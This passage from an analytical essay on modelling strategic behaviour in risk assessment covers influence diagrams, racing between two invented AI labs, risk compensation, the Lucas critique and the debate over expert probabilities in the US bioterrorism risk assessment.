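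Most laws are interventions before adaptation, because governments announce them. Hammond and colleagues apply the method to a British proposal to stop home insurers from charging existing customers more than new ones. The regulator expected customers to gain. In a simplified model with two insurers, however, both raise their prices for new customers after the ban, and the average customer's benefit falls from £52 to about £23.

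That result needs caution because the reported prices after the ban, £288 and £250, don't seem to be an equilibrium of the model. Customers who are willing to switch insurer face a cost of £38, so those at the more expensive firm are indifferent between staying and switching. If they all stay, the cheaper firm has 40% of the market. A policy costs the firm £206 to provide, so it earns 0.4 × (250 − 206), or £17.60 per customer in the market. It could earn £35.60 by charging £295, just below the £296 that a policy is worth to customers. If the indifferent customers all switch instead, the more expensive firm could keep them by cutting its price by £1. The example shows how to pose the regulator's question, but it doesn't settle whether the ban would hurt customers.

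Some interventions are visible only to some actors, as when a government secretly offers one company a subsidy. In *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024) extend the method to these cases, so that each actor responds only to the changes it can see. They build every intervention from four basic operations: fixing a variable, fixing a table or decision rule, adding a variable and removing one. They apply this to taxes, rewards and actors who commit to a policy before the game begins.

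### The deterrence example as a forecast and as a game

Vonk and colleagues first draw their deterrence example as an ordinary influence diagram for the state that sends the warning, with the adversary's attack as a chance node. An analyst must then supply four probabilities of attack, one for each combination of the state's strength (strong or weak) and its warning (explicit or vague). If the analyst estimates them from a period in which only strong states sent explicit warnings, there will be no data on weak states that sent explicit warnings. The analyst would need that data if allies forced the state to be explicit whatever its strength.

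Vonk and colleagues then make the attack the adversary's decision. The analyst now supplies the adversary's utilities instead of the four probabilities. The adversary gains 1 by attacking a weak state and loses 1,000 by attacking a strong one, and we can assume it gets 0 for holding back. The state gets 1 if there is no attack, 0 if attacked when strong, and −1 if attacked when weak. The adversary sees both the warning and the state's strength.

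This game has eight equilibria in which nobody randomises. In all of them the adversary attacks weak states and leaves strong ones alone, so warnings have no effect on whether an attack happens. The state can therefore use any of its four rules for sending warnings. Under each rule there is one warning that strong states never send, and the adversary can plan either to attack or not to attack a strong state that sends it, which makes eight equilibria in total.

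The state's expected utilities given earlier, 1 for an observed explicit warning and 0 for a forced one, come from the equilibrium in which only strong states send explicit warnings. The figure of 1 depends heavily on the choice of equilibrium, and would be 0 if all states sent explicit warnings and −1 if only weak ones did. The figure for a forced warning varies much less. It is 0 in six of the eight equilibria and −0.5 in the other two, where the adversary would attack a strong state for sending an unexpected warning. Subgame perfection rules out this threat because carrying it out would cost the adversary 1,000.

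Telling the adversary about the allies' pressure wouldn't change the answer, because the adversary can see the state's strength and doesn't need to infer it from the warning. The gap between 1 and 0 therefore comes from the difference between observing a warning and forcing one, not from any adaptation by the adversary.

The adversary's information matters much more. If the adversary couldn't see the state's strength, a weak state would copy whichever warning kept strong states safe. The adversary would then face even odds of gaining 1 or losing 1,000, so it would not attack. Removing that information edge cuts the probability of an attack from 50% to 0 in every equilibrium.

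Vonk and colleagues also point out that the state's strength may not be a chance node, since a state can build up its forces. Whether to model it as a decision depends on the question. Strength is more or less fixed for a crisis next week, but it is one of the main choices in a ten-year defence plan.

### The racing network with three actors

The four-node network from the start can be redrawn with a government and two developers, each making its own choices.

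| Node | Type | Arrows from |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Government's decision | None |
| Racing (one node per developer) | That developer's decision | Regulation |
| Safety effort (one node per developer) | That developer's decision | Regulation; both racing decisions |
| Catastrophe | Chance | Both safety efforts |
| Government's utility | Utility | Regulation; catastrophe |
| Developer's utility (one node per developer) | Utility | Regulation; both racing decisions; its own safety effort; catastrophe |

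The relevance test splits the five decisions into three groups. The two safety efforts rely on each other, because a catastrophe at either company harms both. The two racing decisions rely on each other and on the decision rules for safety effort, and regulation relies on all the other decisions. If every node has two values, a single table of all non-random strategies would have about 2.1 million entries. Solving the groups in order instead requires solving eight small games about safety effort, then two about racing, then one choice for the government.

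A small change in what the actors know can mean that the decisions to race and to regulate have to be solved together. Suppose each developer also has private test results, and the government regulates only after seeing who races. The government then needs to know the developers' decision rules to interpret what it sees, and the developers need to know how the government will react.

Vonk and colleagues argue that decision nodes reduce the work of elicitation, because nobody has to estimate probabilities for them. In the racing network, how much work they save depends on how complicated the utilities are. Experts would have to supply 21 probabilities if the five choices were chance nodes, whereas decision nodes require utilities instead. If a developer's utility is simply the sum of its market position, penalties, safety costs and losses in a catastrophe, experts need to supply eight numbers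 per developer and two for the government, for a total of 18. If these parts interact, each developer could need 31 numbers, which would raise the total to 64. Either way, experts also have to estimate the probability of catastrophe for each of the four combinations of safety effort.

Utilities may also be harder to estimate than probabilities. An expert would have to judge how much market share a company would give up to avoid a small chance of catastrophe, and the company may never have worked this out. The modeller also has to decide who the actors are, what each can do and see, how they choose their decision rules, and what to do if there are several equilibria.

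The standard solution also assumes that all the actors know the structure of the game and each other's utilities, which is a strong assumption for rival AI companies. Vonk and colleagues describe a version in which actors are unsure which diagram is correct. This version requires several diagrams, each actor's beliefs about them, and each actor's beliefs about the others' beliefs. Vonk and colleagues warn that the extra complexity may make it impractical.

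### Software and computing costs

Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021) reported in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* that no software existed for these diagrams, and released an open-source implementation. The resulting Python library, PyCID, takes as input a list of arrows, the owner of each decision and utility node, and the tables. As of 2023, it could find all the equilibria in which no actor randomises. For two actors, it could also find the randomised equilibria by passing the game to a separate solver.

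Computing time depends on how well the game splits into parts. Hammond and colleagues designed a test game that splits into pairs. With nine players, finding an equilibrium was about a thousand times faster using the diagram than using a game tree. A game that doesn't split doesn't get this speedup, and finding even an approximate equilibrium can take far too long when there are many players.

Influence diagrams are also awkward when earlier decisions determine which later ones arise. If a developer that drops out of the race makes no further choices, a game tree ends that branch, while a basic influence diagram still needs table entries for choices that never arise. Koller and Milch note that this can make the diagram exponentially larger than the tree.

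With three actors and two options per choice, computing time is a minor concern. Most of the work is finding out what the actors want and know. Vonk and colleagues found separate tools for elicitation and for solving games, and recommended building one that does both. They also knew of no version that combines games with causal models of change over time, which a modeller would need to follow a race over several years.

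## When a chance node gives the wrong answer

Developers and governments base their choices partly on other things in the model, such as the risk of catastrophe, the law and what rivals are doing. A chance node with a fixed probability table keeps their behaviour the same when those things change, so the model misjudges policies that change them. Any step of this argument can fail, in which case a chance node may do no harm.

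### Forecasts without a change of policy

A city can forecast tomorrow's traffic from past counts without knowing why anyone is driving. The counts already reflect the drivers' reasons and how those reasons depend on other drivers.

The same is true of games, because a game with fixed decision rules is a Bayesian network, as Hammond and colleagues note. A modeller who only wants to predict can therefore put the same probabilities into chance nodes and get the same forecast for every variable, without knowing what any actor wants.

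The table also has to be right for the period of the forecast. If a new law will take effect next year, a forecast for that year has to include the reaction to it, which past frequencies may not reflect.

### Two labs and a safety technique

In this invented example, two AI labs each decide whether to be careful or to race. The risk of catastrophe is 2% if both are careful, 10% if one races and 20% if both race. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a prize worth 1. A lab that races alone wins with probability 0.9, and labs that make the same choice each win with probability 0.5. If there is a catastrophe, each lab loses 5. Researchers then discover a safety technique that halves every risk, and both labs hear about it.

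| Lab | Rival | Risk before | Lab's expected payoff before | Risk after | Lab's expected payoff after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 2% | 0.98 × 0.5 − 0.02 × 5 = 0.39 | 1% | 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.01 × 5 = 0.445 |
| Races | Careful | 10% | 0.90 × 0.9 − 0.10 × 5 = 0.31 | 5% | 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.605 |
| Careful | Races | 10% | 0.90 × 0.1 − 0.10 × 5 = −0.41 | 5% | 0.95 × 0.1 − 0.05 × 5 = −0.155 |
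| Races | Races | 20% | 0.80 × 0.5 − 0.20 × 5 = −0.60 | 10% | 0.90 × 0.5 − 0.10 × 5 = −0.05 |

Before the discovery, a lab does better by being careful than by racing, whether its rival is careful (0.39 against 0.31) or racing (−0.41 against −0.60). Being careful is therefore the dominant choice, so both labs are careful and the risk is 2%. A modeller who had watched them for years would put the probability of racing at 0% and correctly forecast a 2% risk.

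If we add the technique to this network and leave the labs' behaviour unchanged, the network predicts that the risk will halve to 1%. But the technique also makes racing less dangerous for the lab that races. Each lab now does better by racing, whether its rival is careful (0.605 against 0.445) or racing (−0.05 against −0.155). Both labs therefore race, and the risk rises to 10%, five times its level without the technique.

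The labs lose too, since each lab's expected payoff drops from 0.39 to −0.05. Each would get 0.445 if both stayed careful, but neither can ensure that alone. The technique couldn't make a single decision maker who understood it worse off, because the decision maker could always act as before.

The size of the improvement matters a great deal:

| Cut in every risk | What the labs do | Risk if behaviour stayed the same | Risk after the labs react |
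|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Both are careful | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 25% | One races | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| 50% | Both race | 1% | 10% |
| 75% | Both race | 0.5% | 5% |
| 95% | Both race | 0.1% | 1% |

If the technique removes less than a sixth of the risk, the labs don't change their behaviour and the fixed table is exactly right. Above that, at least one lab races, and the technique has to remove more than 90% of the risk to leave the world safer than it was at the start. (With a 25% cut, each lab wants to do the opposite of its rival. There is also an equilibrium in which both randomise, with a risk of 7.7%.)

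The result also depends on how much each lab would lose in a catastrophe. If the loss were 10, both labs would stay careful even with a technique that halves every risk, and the network's answer of 1% would be correct. If the loss were only 2, both would have been racing from the start, and the technique would reduce the risk from 20% to 10%, as a fixed table also predicts. The risk rises all the way from 2% to 10% only if the loss is between 4 and about 7. A chance node therefore gives the wrong answer only if the actors' reasons depend on the rest of the model and the policy changes those reasons enough to change a decision.

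Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found similar tipping points in a more detailed model of two rival states. In each period, a state can deploy a technology or wait to understand it better. More capable versions are more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. In one numerical case, with one state ahead and fairly low hostility, both states always deploy the most capable version they can if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Between about 17% and 20%, there is an equilibrium in which the state that is behind waits, and above 20% there is one in which the leader waits too. In the safest equilibrium, the overall risk of disaster therefore drops at each of these two thresholds, because one more state is deterred from deploying.

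In Stafford and colleagues' model, safer technology lowers the overall risk as long as the states' strategies stay the same. But it can also move the states to a more reckless equilibrium, which can more than cancel the benefit. The model suggests that safety improvements are more likely to help when the rivals are bitter enemies, because such rivals will deploy even quite dangerous technology and so can't become much more reckless.

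### Correlated choices and several equilibria

Now suppose that the risk when both labs race is 15% instead of 20%, and nobody has discovered the technique yet. A lab with a careful rival still prefers to be careful (0.39 against 0.31). A lab with a racing rival now prefers to race, because racing gives it 0.85 × 0.5 − 0.15 × 5 = −0.325, compared with −0.41 for being careful. Each lab wants to match the other, so there is one equilibrium where both are careful, with a 2% risk, and another where both race, with a 15% risk. There is also a third, in which each lab races with probability 48%, but it is unstable because a lab that comes to think its rival is even slightly more likely to race will race for certain.

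Suppose experts think the labs have a 60% chance of ending up in the racing equilibrium. The average risk is then 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 15%, or 9.8%. This is a reasonable forecast, but a 60% probability of racing doesn't describe how the labs behave in any equilibrium.

The choices are also perfectly correlated. A network with a separate 60% node for each lab, and no arrow between them, gives a 48% chance that exactly one lab races, an outcome the experts think won't happen. Its overall risk estimate, 10.5%, is close to the correct figure, but the network would greatly overstate the value of a policy aimed at labs that race alone.

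Adding an arrow from Lab A to Lab B, with a table in which B copies A, corrects the forecast, but the model can still get the effects of policy wrong. If the government forces one lab to be careful and the other lab knows this, the other will choose to be careful too, and the risk will be 2%. The network gives this answer when the government forces Lab A. When the government forces Lab B, however, we delete the arrow into B, and A still races with probability 60%. The network then gives a risk of 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 10%, or 6.8%. Because the labs are identical, reversing the arrow would produce the same error when the government forces Lab A.

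Averaging over equilibria also hides the fact that the safety technique can increase risk. With the risks halved to 1%, 5% and 7.5%, racing is dominant again, so the risk is 7.5% whichever equilibrium the labs were in before. That is half the earlier risk if the labs were racing, but nearly four times the earlier risk if they were careful. The average shows only a fall from 9.8% to 7.5%. A government deciding whether to support the technique needs to know which equilibrium the labs are in, and it may be able to find out. Hammond and colleagues make predictions using only the equilibria consistent with the evidence, so one confirmed case of racing would rule out the careful equilibrium.

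Stafford and colleagues report that the gap between their safest and most dangerous equilibria is largest when each side will hold back only if it expects the other to. They base their main results on the safest equilibrium, so those results describe the best case.

### What the actors know

In the original example, the technique is harmful only because the labs know about it. If a chip manufacturer built the technique into its hardware without telling anyone, both labs would stay careful and the risk would fall to 1%, as the network predicts. Labs that don't know about a change keep their existing decision rules, so a fixed table gives the right answer. If only one lab found out, it would race alone and the risk would be 5%.

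Knowing a rival's choice can matter just as much. In the version where the labs want to match each other, suppose that Lab B sees Lab A's choice before making its own. Lab A knows that B will match it, so A gets 0.39 if both are careful and −0.325 if both race. A chooses to be careful, B does the same, and the risk is 2%. An inspection agreement that made A's choice visible could therefore cut the risk from 15% to 2% with no change in the technology. It wouldn't help in the original example after the discovery, because there each lab prefers to race whatever its rival does.

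A network with fixed probability tables for racing would show no benefit from inspections in either case, because inspections, like fines and legal liability, affect the risk of catastrophe only by changing behaviour. Models with fixed tables can therefore overestimate the benefit of technical fixes, as with the safety technique, and show no benefit from policies that work through incentives or information.

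### The Lucas critique

Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). The large economic models of the time had equations for how households and firms responded to factors such as income and taxes, with coefficients estimated from past data. To judge a policy, economists changed the policy variables, kept the coefficients and simulated the result. Lucas objected that the coefficients depended on people's decision rules, and that people who understood the new policy would adopt different rules.

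One of Lucas's examples concerns inflation. Suppliers see the price of their own product rise, but can't tell right away whether prices in general are rising too. They therefore produce more when inflation is higher than they expected. In simplified form,

$$\text{output}=\text{normal output}+c\,(\text{actual inflation}-\text{expected inflation}).$$

Suppose inflation has averaged 2% for years and everyone expects 2%. The data will show a stable relationship in which every extra point of inflation comes with $c$ more output. A government might conclude that it can raise output permanently by keeping inflation at 5%. But once people expect 5%, the term in brackets is zero again and output returns to normal.

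A fixed relationship can also lead a model to underestimate a policy's effect. Economists had estimated the effect of a tax credit for business investment by assuming that companies would expect it to last forever. Governments often intended such credits to be temporary, which gives companies a reason to invest before the credit ends. Lucas calculated that introducing a credit that came and went frequently could increase companies' desired capital about seven times as much as the standard method implied. For a credit that was typically off for five years and on for one, the increase was about 4.5 times as large as the standard method implied.

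Lucas accepted that these models were good at short-term forecasting. He attributed some of their success to forecasters, who shifted an equation's constant when it had been wrong in the same direction for several periods. These adjustments can keep forecasts accurate while people's behaviour gradually changes, but they don't help predict how people will respond to an untried policy. A good forecasting record is therefore weak evidence that a model can compare policies.

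Lucas's approach still lets the analyst set the government's policy as an input. In *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, Grossman describes an objection by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon that the approach is therefore open to its own criticism, since governments make choices too. Grossman proposes modelling policy as a choice and separates forecasts from counterfactuals (questions about what would happen under a different policy). This distinction is useful for AI regulation because a forecast for 2030 should let governments react to accidents and to each other, while a legislator comparing two bills can reasonably treat each bill as given.

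### How much safety people give back

The two labs gave up far more safety than the technique provided. Researchers call this kind of behaviour risk compensation and have studied it mostly in road users. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers who wear seat belts feel safer and drive less carefully. If so, seat belt laws should lead to more deaths among pedestrians and cyclists.

Using US data from 1983 to 2019, Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) found in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* that laws allowing police to stop drivers just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths among people in vehicles by 5% to 9%. Most analyses showed no detectable change in deaths among people outside vehicles. A few showed an increase, including some that gave more weight to states with larger populations, so the data don't rule out that drivers compensated somewhat by driving less carefully.

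Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues (2023), in *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, found that people do come closer to someone wearing a mask, but only slightly. In more than 4,500 encounters in Paris, experimenters with or without a mask asked pedestrians for directions. The pedestrians came 1 to 4 centimetres closer when the experimenter wore a mask. In a virtual reality experiment with 64 participants, people stood 12% to 18% closer to masked characters. Participants who didn't think the mask reduced their risk of infection showed no clear change in distance, which suggests that people were responding to the perceived risk. Even when the researchers assumed that a mask only halves the risk of infection and that people come 15 centimetres closer, the mask reduced the risk overall.

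Racing drivers are a closer comparison with AI labs because they gain by taking risks. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, studied NASCAR, the American stock car series. According to the New Zealand Initiative's *Does society's suppression of risk actually increase risk-taking behaviour?*, they found that safer cars led to more crashes but fewer injuries. In Formula One, riskier driving seems to have cancelled the whole safety benefit, as *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior* estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

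The findings for other kinds of equipment are mixed. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* reviews one study in which cyclists rode no faster with helmets and another in which men rode faster with them but women didn't.

Seat belts and masks kept most of their benefit, and even in Formula One the benefit was fully offset but harm did not increase, so a reversal as large as the one in the two-lab example looks unusual. But labs may respond differently from drivers. A reckless driver is likely to be hurt in the crash, whereas most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the lab that caused it. Drivers can also speed up slightly, while the labs in the example have only two options, which makes their reaction more abrupt. Evidence from two motor sports is not enough to estimate how much AI companies would compensate, but it makes it hard to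 defend assuming that they wouldn't compensate at all.

### Adding arrows from policy to behaviour

A defender of chance nodes can reply that the wrong answer comes from incomplete tables. The modeller can draw an arrow from each policy to the behaviour it might affect, then ask experts how the actors would respond. In the two-lab example, the modeller would add an arrow from the safety technique to each lab's choice. If the table gives a 0% probability of racing without the technique and 100% with it, the network correctly predicts a 10% risk.

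Lucas suggested much the same thing. He wrote the state of the economy in the next period as

$$y_{t+1}=F(y_t,\,x_t,\,\theta(\lambda),\,\varepsilon_t),$$

where $y_t$ is its current state, $x_t$ is the current setting of policy, and $\varepsilon_t$ stands for random shocks. The coefficients $\theta$, which describe people's behaviour, now depend on the policy rule $\lambda$. The table for a chance node with an arrow from policy is a version of $\theta(\lambda)$.

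This reply is strong because experts may know that a company's management is cautious, or that a government rarely enforces its own rules, even if they couldn't write down either actor's utilities. Their estimates can also be useful when they are rough. Suppose there is a probability $p$ that both labs switch to racing after the technique arrives, and otherwise both stay careful. The risk is then 1% + 9% × $p$, which is higher than the original 2% if $p$ is more than about 11%. The experts only need to judge whether $p$ is above or below that figure.

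Economists can sometimes measure these responses instead of asking experts. In *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, McKay and Wolf (2023) show how to predict the effects of a new interest-rate rule from the effects of past interest-rate surprises, including news about future rates. They combine the surprises so that people would expect the same path of interest rates as under the new rule. Two types of surprise were enough to closely approximate several alternative rules, though not a fixed interest rate.

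Their method assumes that people care about the path of rates they expect, not the reasons for it, and that a change twice as large has twice the effect. They consider it poorly suited to large changes, such as a new inflation target, and to cases where the public treats a policy decision as a clue to something only the government knows. If a rule allows several equilibria, the method finds only one. These limits would be a serious problem for AI policy, because there have been few comparable laws to learn from, labs and governments both have private information, and reactions may not be proportional. In the two-lab example, a researcher who measured the response to a 10% cut in risk would find no change in behaviour and might expect none from a 50% cut.

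Extra arrows also don't make it easy to predict the effects of policies in combination. Suppose that the government can fine a lab 0.2 for racing:

| | No fine | Fine of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| No technique | 2% risk | 2% risk |
| Technique | 10% risk | 1% risk |

An expert who considered each policy separately would correctly say that the fine achieves nothing and the technique makes things worse, but the two together give the lowest risk in the table. A modeller relying on experts has to ask about each combination, and ten yes-or-no policies have 1,024 combinations. A modeller who has the payoffs can calculate the risk under every combination, and can also find that any fine above 0.16 would keep both labs careful.

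The experts' answers also have to be consistent with each other. For the technique that cuts every risk by 25%, a different expert might estimate each lab's response. If each expert assumes that the other lab will stay careful, racing has a slightly higher payoff (0.4575 against 0.4175), so both predict that their lab will race, and the network gives a 15% risk. But neither lab would want to race if it expected the other to, and in the equilibria where neither lab randomises, only one races and the risk is 7.5%. The experts could fix this by discussing what each lab expects the other to do, but they would then be solving the game informally.

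A formal game makes that reasoning explicit, but the modeller still has to estimate the payoffs. If a catastrophe would lower each lab's payoff by 10 but the modeller assumes 5, the game will predict that the technique raises the risk to 10%. The risk would actually fall to 1%, as the network with the old, fixed table predicts.

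## The dispute over probabilities in terrorism risk assessment

Terrorism analysts have also disagreed about whether to forecast other people's choices or derive them from what those people want. A 2004 presidential directive ordered the US government to assess biological threats every two years, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006. DHS used probabilities estimated by experts for terrorists' choices, which started a long argument between the assessment's producers and reviewers.

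### Expert probabilities in the 2006 assessment

The assessment ranked 28 biological agents (27 natural pathogens and one drug-resistant strain of anthrax) by the risk each would pose in a terrorist attack. Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008) describe the method in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. DHS's contractor built an event tree, which starts with one event and branches through the events that could follow. This tree started with terrorists deciding to attack and branched through their choice of target, choice of pathogen and attempts to acquire it. Dozens of biological weapons experts supplied the probabilities, and computer simulations estimated the consequences. The tree had 18 stages and the model took several days to run, according to slides by the statistician David Banks published by NISS, a US statistics institute.

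Each path's risk is the product of its probabilities and consequences, and each agent's total risk is the sum over all paths that involve it.

The tree also assigned probabilities to the government's defensive choices, so every choice on both sides was a chance node.

### The call to model intelligent adversaries

DHS asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review the method. Its committee concluded in 2008 that the probability of a terrorist's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". The committee argued that terrorists watch US defences and keep adjusting their tactics, whereas the experts' probabilities were based on past events. It recommended models in which terrorists are intelligent adversaries who observe defensive preparations and pursue their own objectives. It also reported mathematical errors and needless complexity in the assessment,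 and told DHS not to base decisions on it until these problems were fixed.

Parnell, Borio and colleagues, all members of the committee, compared the method to forecasting the attacks of September 11, 2001. Experts would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center as a target and planes as a weapon. Multiplying these probabilities by the number of deaths would have made the attack look insignificant. The comparison is weaker than it seems because any one plot is unlikely in advance, even if terrorists plan carefully, and an event tree adds up the risks of all the plots. The total is too low only if the probabilities are too low. A stronger objection is that the method keeps the probabilities fixed even when the government improves its defences.

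The committee offered three alternatives. One was a decision tree drawn from the terrorists' point of view, with their choices as decision nodes and US actions as chance nodes. Another was a game model with randomly varying consequences. The third, which the committee describes in *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, has three stages:

1. The government chooses a set of defences $d$, which are large enough for attackers to notice.
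2. The attacker sees the defences and chooses the attack $a$ that does the most expected damage.
3. The government limits the damage with a response $m$, using only what it bought in the first stage.

In symbols, the government looks for the defences that solve

$$\min_d\ \max_a\ \min_m\ \left(\text{damage}_{d,a}-\text{damage prevented}_{d,a,m}\right).$$

A vaccine, for example, can save lives in the third stage only if the government stockpiled it in the first.

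Gregory Parnell, who chaired the committee, went on to develop a defender-attacker-defender model for bioterrorism. Parnell, Smith and Moxley compared it with standard probabilistic risk assessment in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (2010). The attacker in their model bases its decisions on what it has learned so far, including the defender's actions. They kept probabilities for attackers' capabilities, targets' vulnerabilities and the consequences of an attack. Parnell said in Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk* that treating adversaries' decisions as uncertain hazards can change the risk ranking and may underestimate the risk.

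An invented example with three pathogens shows how both can happen. For simplicity, we assume that an attack is certain and that the terrorists can obtain any of the three.

| Pathogen | Experts' probability that terrorists choose it | Deaths if they do | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70% | 1,000 | 700 |
| Y | 25% | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Z | 5% | 30,000 | 1,500 |

With expert probabilities, Y ranks as the most dangerous pathogen and expected deaths total 4,700. Terrorists who want to kill as many people as possible would choose Z, which moves Z to the top of the ranking and raises expected deaths to 30,000.

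The two methods also lead to different choices of defence. Suppose the government can buy a vaccine against either Y or Z that would prevent 90% of the deaths from that pathogen. If the experts' probabilities stay fixed, the vaccine against Y saves an expected 2,250 lives and the one against Z saves 1,350. If the terrorists maximise deaths, the vaccine against Y saves nobody because they use Z anyway, while the one against Z saves 20,000 lives because they switch to Y.

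### The defence of expert probabilities

DHS (2008) replied that intelligence analysts had discussed terrorists' objectives and decision processes before giving probabilities, so the numbers already reflected an intelligent adversary. It also objected that the committee's models amounted to planning for the worst case. A biological attack takes many steps whose effects are hard to foresee, and even the US government can't always predict the consequences after years of modelling. DHS argued that terrorists would act on the consequences they expect, which may be quite different from the real ones, and that nobody has data on those expectations.

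This is a serious objection to the committee's models. If the terrorists in the example wrongly believed that Z would kill only 5,000 people, they would choose Y, and the vaccine against Z would save nobody. A model that derives attackers' choices from their goals must also represent their beliefs accurately.

DHS also commissioned the risk analysts Detlof von Winterfeldt and Barry Ezell to poll seven experts. According to their letter, which DHS attached to its reply, five agreed that probabilistic risk assessment and event trees are useful for assessing terrorism risk, and the other two had reservations about using them alone. The experts weren't necessarily familiar with the 2006 assessment, so the poll supports the general method but not the way DHS had applied it.

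Ezell, Bennett, von Winterfeldt and two colleagues then made the full case for expert probabilities in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They start from the idea that a probability is always a degree of belief given what someone knows. An expert's probability of an attack depends on current defences and on the terrorists' current motives and capabilities, and they see "no fundamental difference" between this and an engineer's probability of a pump failure, which depends on the pump's condition. If the government adds a defence, the experts should reassess. For example, if airliners are equipped to counter shoulder-fired missiles, terrorists may well give up on such missiles, and a new estimate should reflect that.

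Ezell and colleagues admit that the probability of an attack is usually the hardest part of the calculation. Experts find it easier to compare two attacks than to give either one an absolute probability. It is also nearly impossible to tell whether terrorists have noticed a new defence, or how far they have changed their plans because of it. Ezell and colleagues therefore suggest showing decision makers the original estimate alongside the revised one.

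Their argument for using numbers at all draws on a 1951 US intelligence report that called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but readers at the State Department assumed much lower odds. When Kent asked the other authors what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Stating a number would have exposed this disagreement, whether or not the forecast was any good.

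Ezell and colleagues describe four ways to represent an attacker and a defender:

| | Defender's choices are chance nodes | Defender's choices are decision nodes |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker's choices are chance nodes** | Event tree, as in the 2006 assessment | Decision tree for the defender |
| **Attacker's choices are decision nodes** | Decision tree for the attacker, as in one of the committee's alternatives | Game between the two |

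They conclude that each has advantages and disadvantages and that none is "correct". That seems right in general, but the four are not equally useful for any given question. A government choosing between defences has to either model its own choices as decision nodes or rebuild the model for each defence. Analysts using the committee's decision tree for the attacker would likewise have to rerun it with new probabilities whenever the defences changed.

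Part of the disagreement was about the assessment's purpose. An appendix to the National Academies review calls the 2006 model descriptive and its own three-stage model prescriptive, meaning that it is used to recommend what to buy. Advice on new defences requires a forecast for each option, so the reassessment that Ezell and colleagues propose becomes a much larger task.

*A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (Merrick and Parnell, 2011) compares several of these techniques on one problem, screening shipping containers for radioactive material. It finds that directly judging the probabilities of an attacker's choices is complex, especially because the attacker adapts to the defender. Models of the attacker's decision, including adversarial risk analysis, break this judgment into smaller parts and show how the risk shifts when defences change.

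Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Steven Bennett, one of Ezell's co-authors, had managed the 2006 assessment, and Parnell was promoting the kind of model that his committee had recommended.

### Rankings that attackers can read

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) is a reply to Ezell and colleagues. Gerald Brown had served on the committee and helped design the three-stage model. He and Louis Anthony Cox argue that conditioning on present knowledge works differently for terrorists than for pumps, because terrorists may know the estimate.

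Suppose that experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and that the attacker learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably wouldn't work. That leaves the attack in the middle. Learning the ranking has made it wrong, since the attacks it lists as most likely now have no chance of happening. Revising the ranking doesn't help, because if the experts move the middle attack to the top, the attacker will choose whichever one is now in the middle.

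Suppose instead that the attacker does not know which attack would work and tries the one that the defender ranks as most likely to succeed. The ranking then correctly predicts where the attack will come, because the attacker follows it. Brown and Cox point out that a random ranking would be just as accurate as one from experts.

An expert could produce the same ranking in these two situations and be right in one and completely wrong in the other, because the ranking leaves out the attacker's decision rule. Both examples assume that the attacker sees the results, but DHS originally classified its 2006 report as secret. Secrecy would prevent these particular problems, although attackers might still infer some of the ranking from which targets the government protects.

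### Decision rules behind the data

Other examples in the paper cause trouble even if the estimates stay secret. A common formula for the risk of terrorism, which Ezell and colleagues also use, is

$$\text{risk}=P(\text{attack})\times P(\text{success}\mid\text{attack})\times\text{consequences}.$$

Brown and Cox observe that the middle term, the probability of success given an attack, depends on the attacker's patience. Suppose that the chance of success changes from day to day and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. An attacker who waits for at least a 90% chance will attack on about one day in ten and succeed 95% of the time. An attacker who waits for at least a 50% chance can attack on half of all days but will succeed only 75% of the time. The defences are the same in both cases, so the probability depends on the attacker as well as the target.

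An attacker who knows the defender's estimate may also use it to decide how long to wait. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who treats the estimate as an upper limit on the chance of success and attacks once the chance reaches half of that limit. If the chance rises gradually, an estimate of 80% leads to an attack at 40%. If the defender then corrects the estimate to 40%, that leads to an attack at 20%.

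Past data can mislead in a similar way. In another of their examples, the defender has records of two types of attack, but only the attackers know which attacks involved elite members of the group.

| Attackers | Type 1 attacks that succeeded | Type 2 attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

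Both elite and ordinary attackers succeed almost twice as often with type 2 attacks as with type 1. Type 1 looks more dangerous in the bottom row only because elite members carried out most of those attacks. The defender sees only that row and concludes that type 1 is about four times as likely to succeed, so making type 1 attacks harder seems sensible even if some attackers switch to type 2. If all the attackers switched and each group kept its type 2 success rate, the overall share of successful attacks would rise from 29% to 49%.

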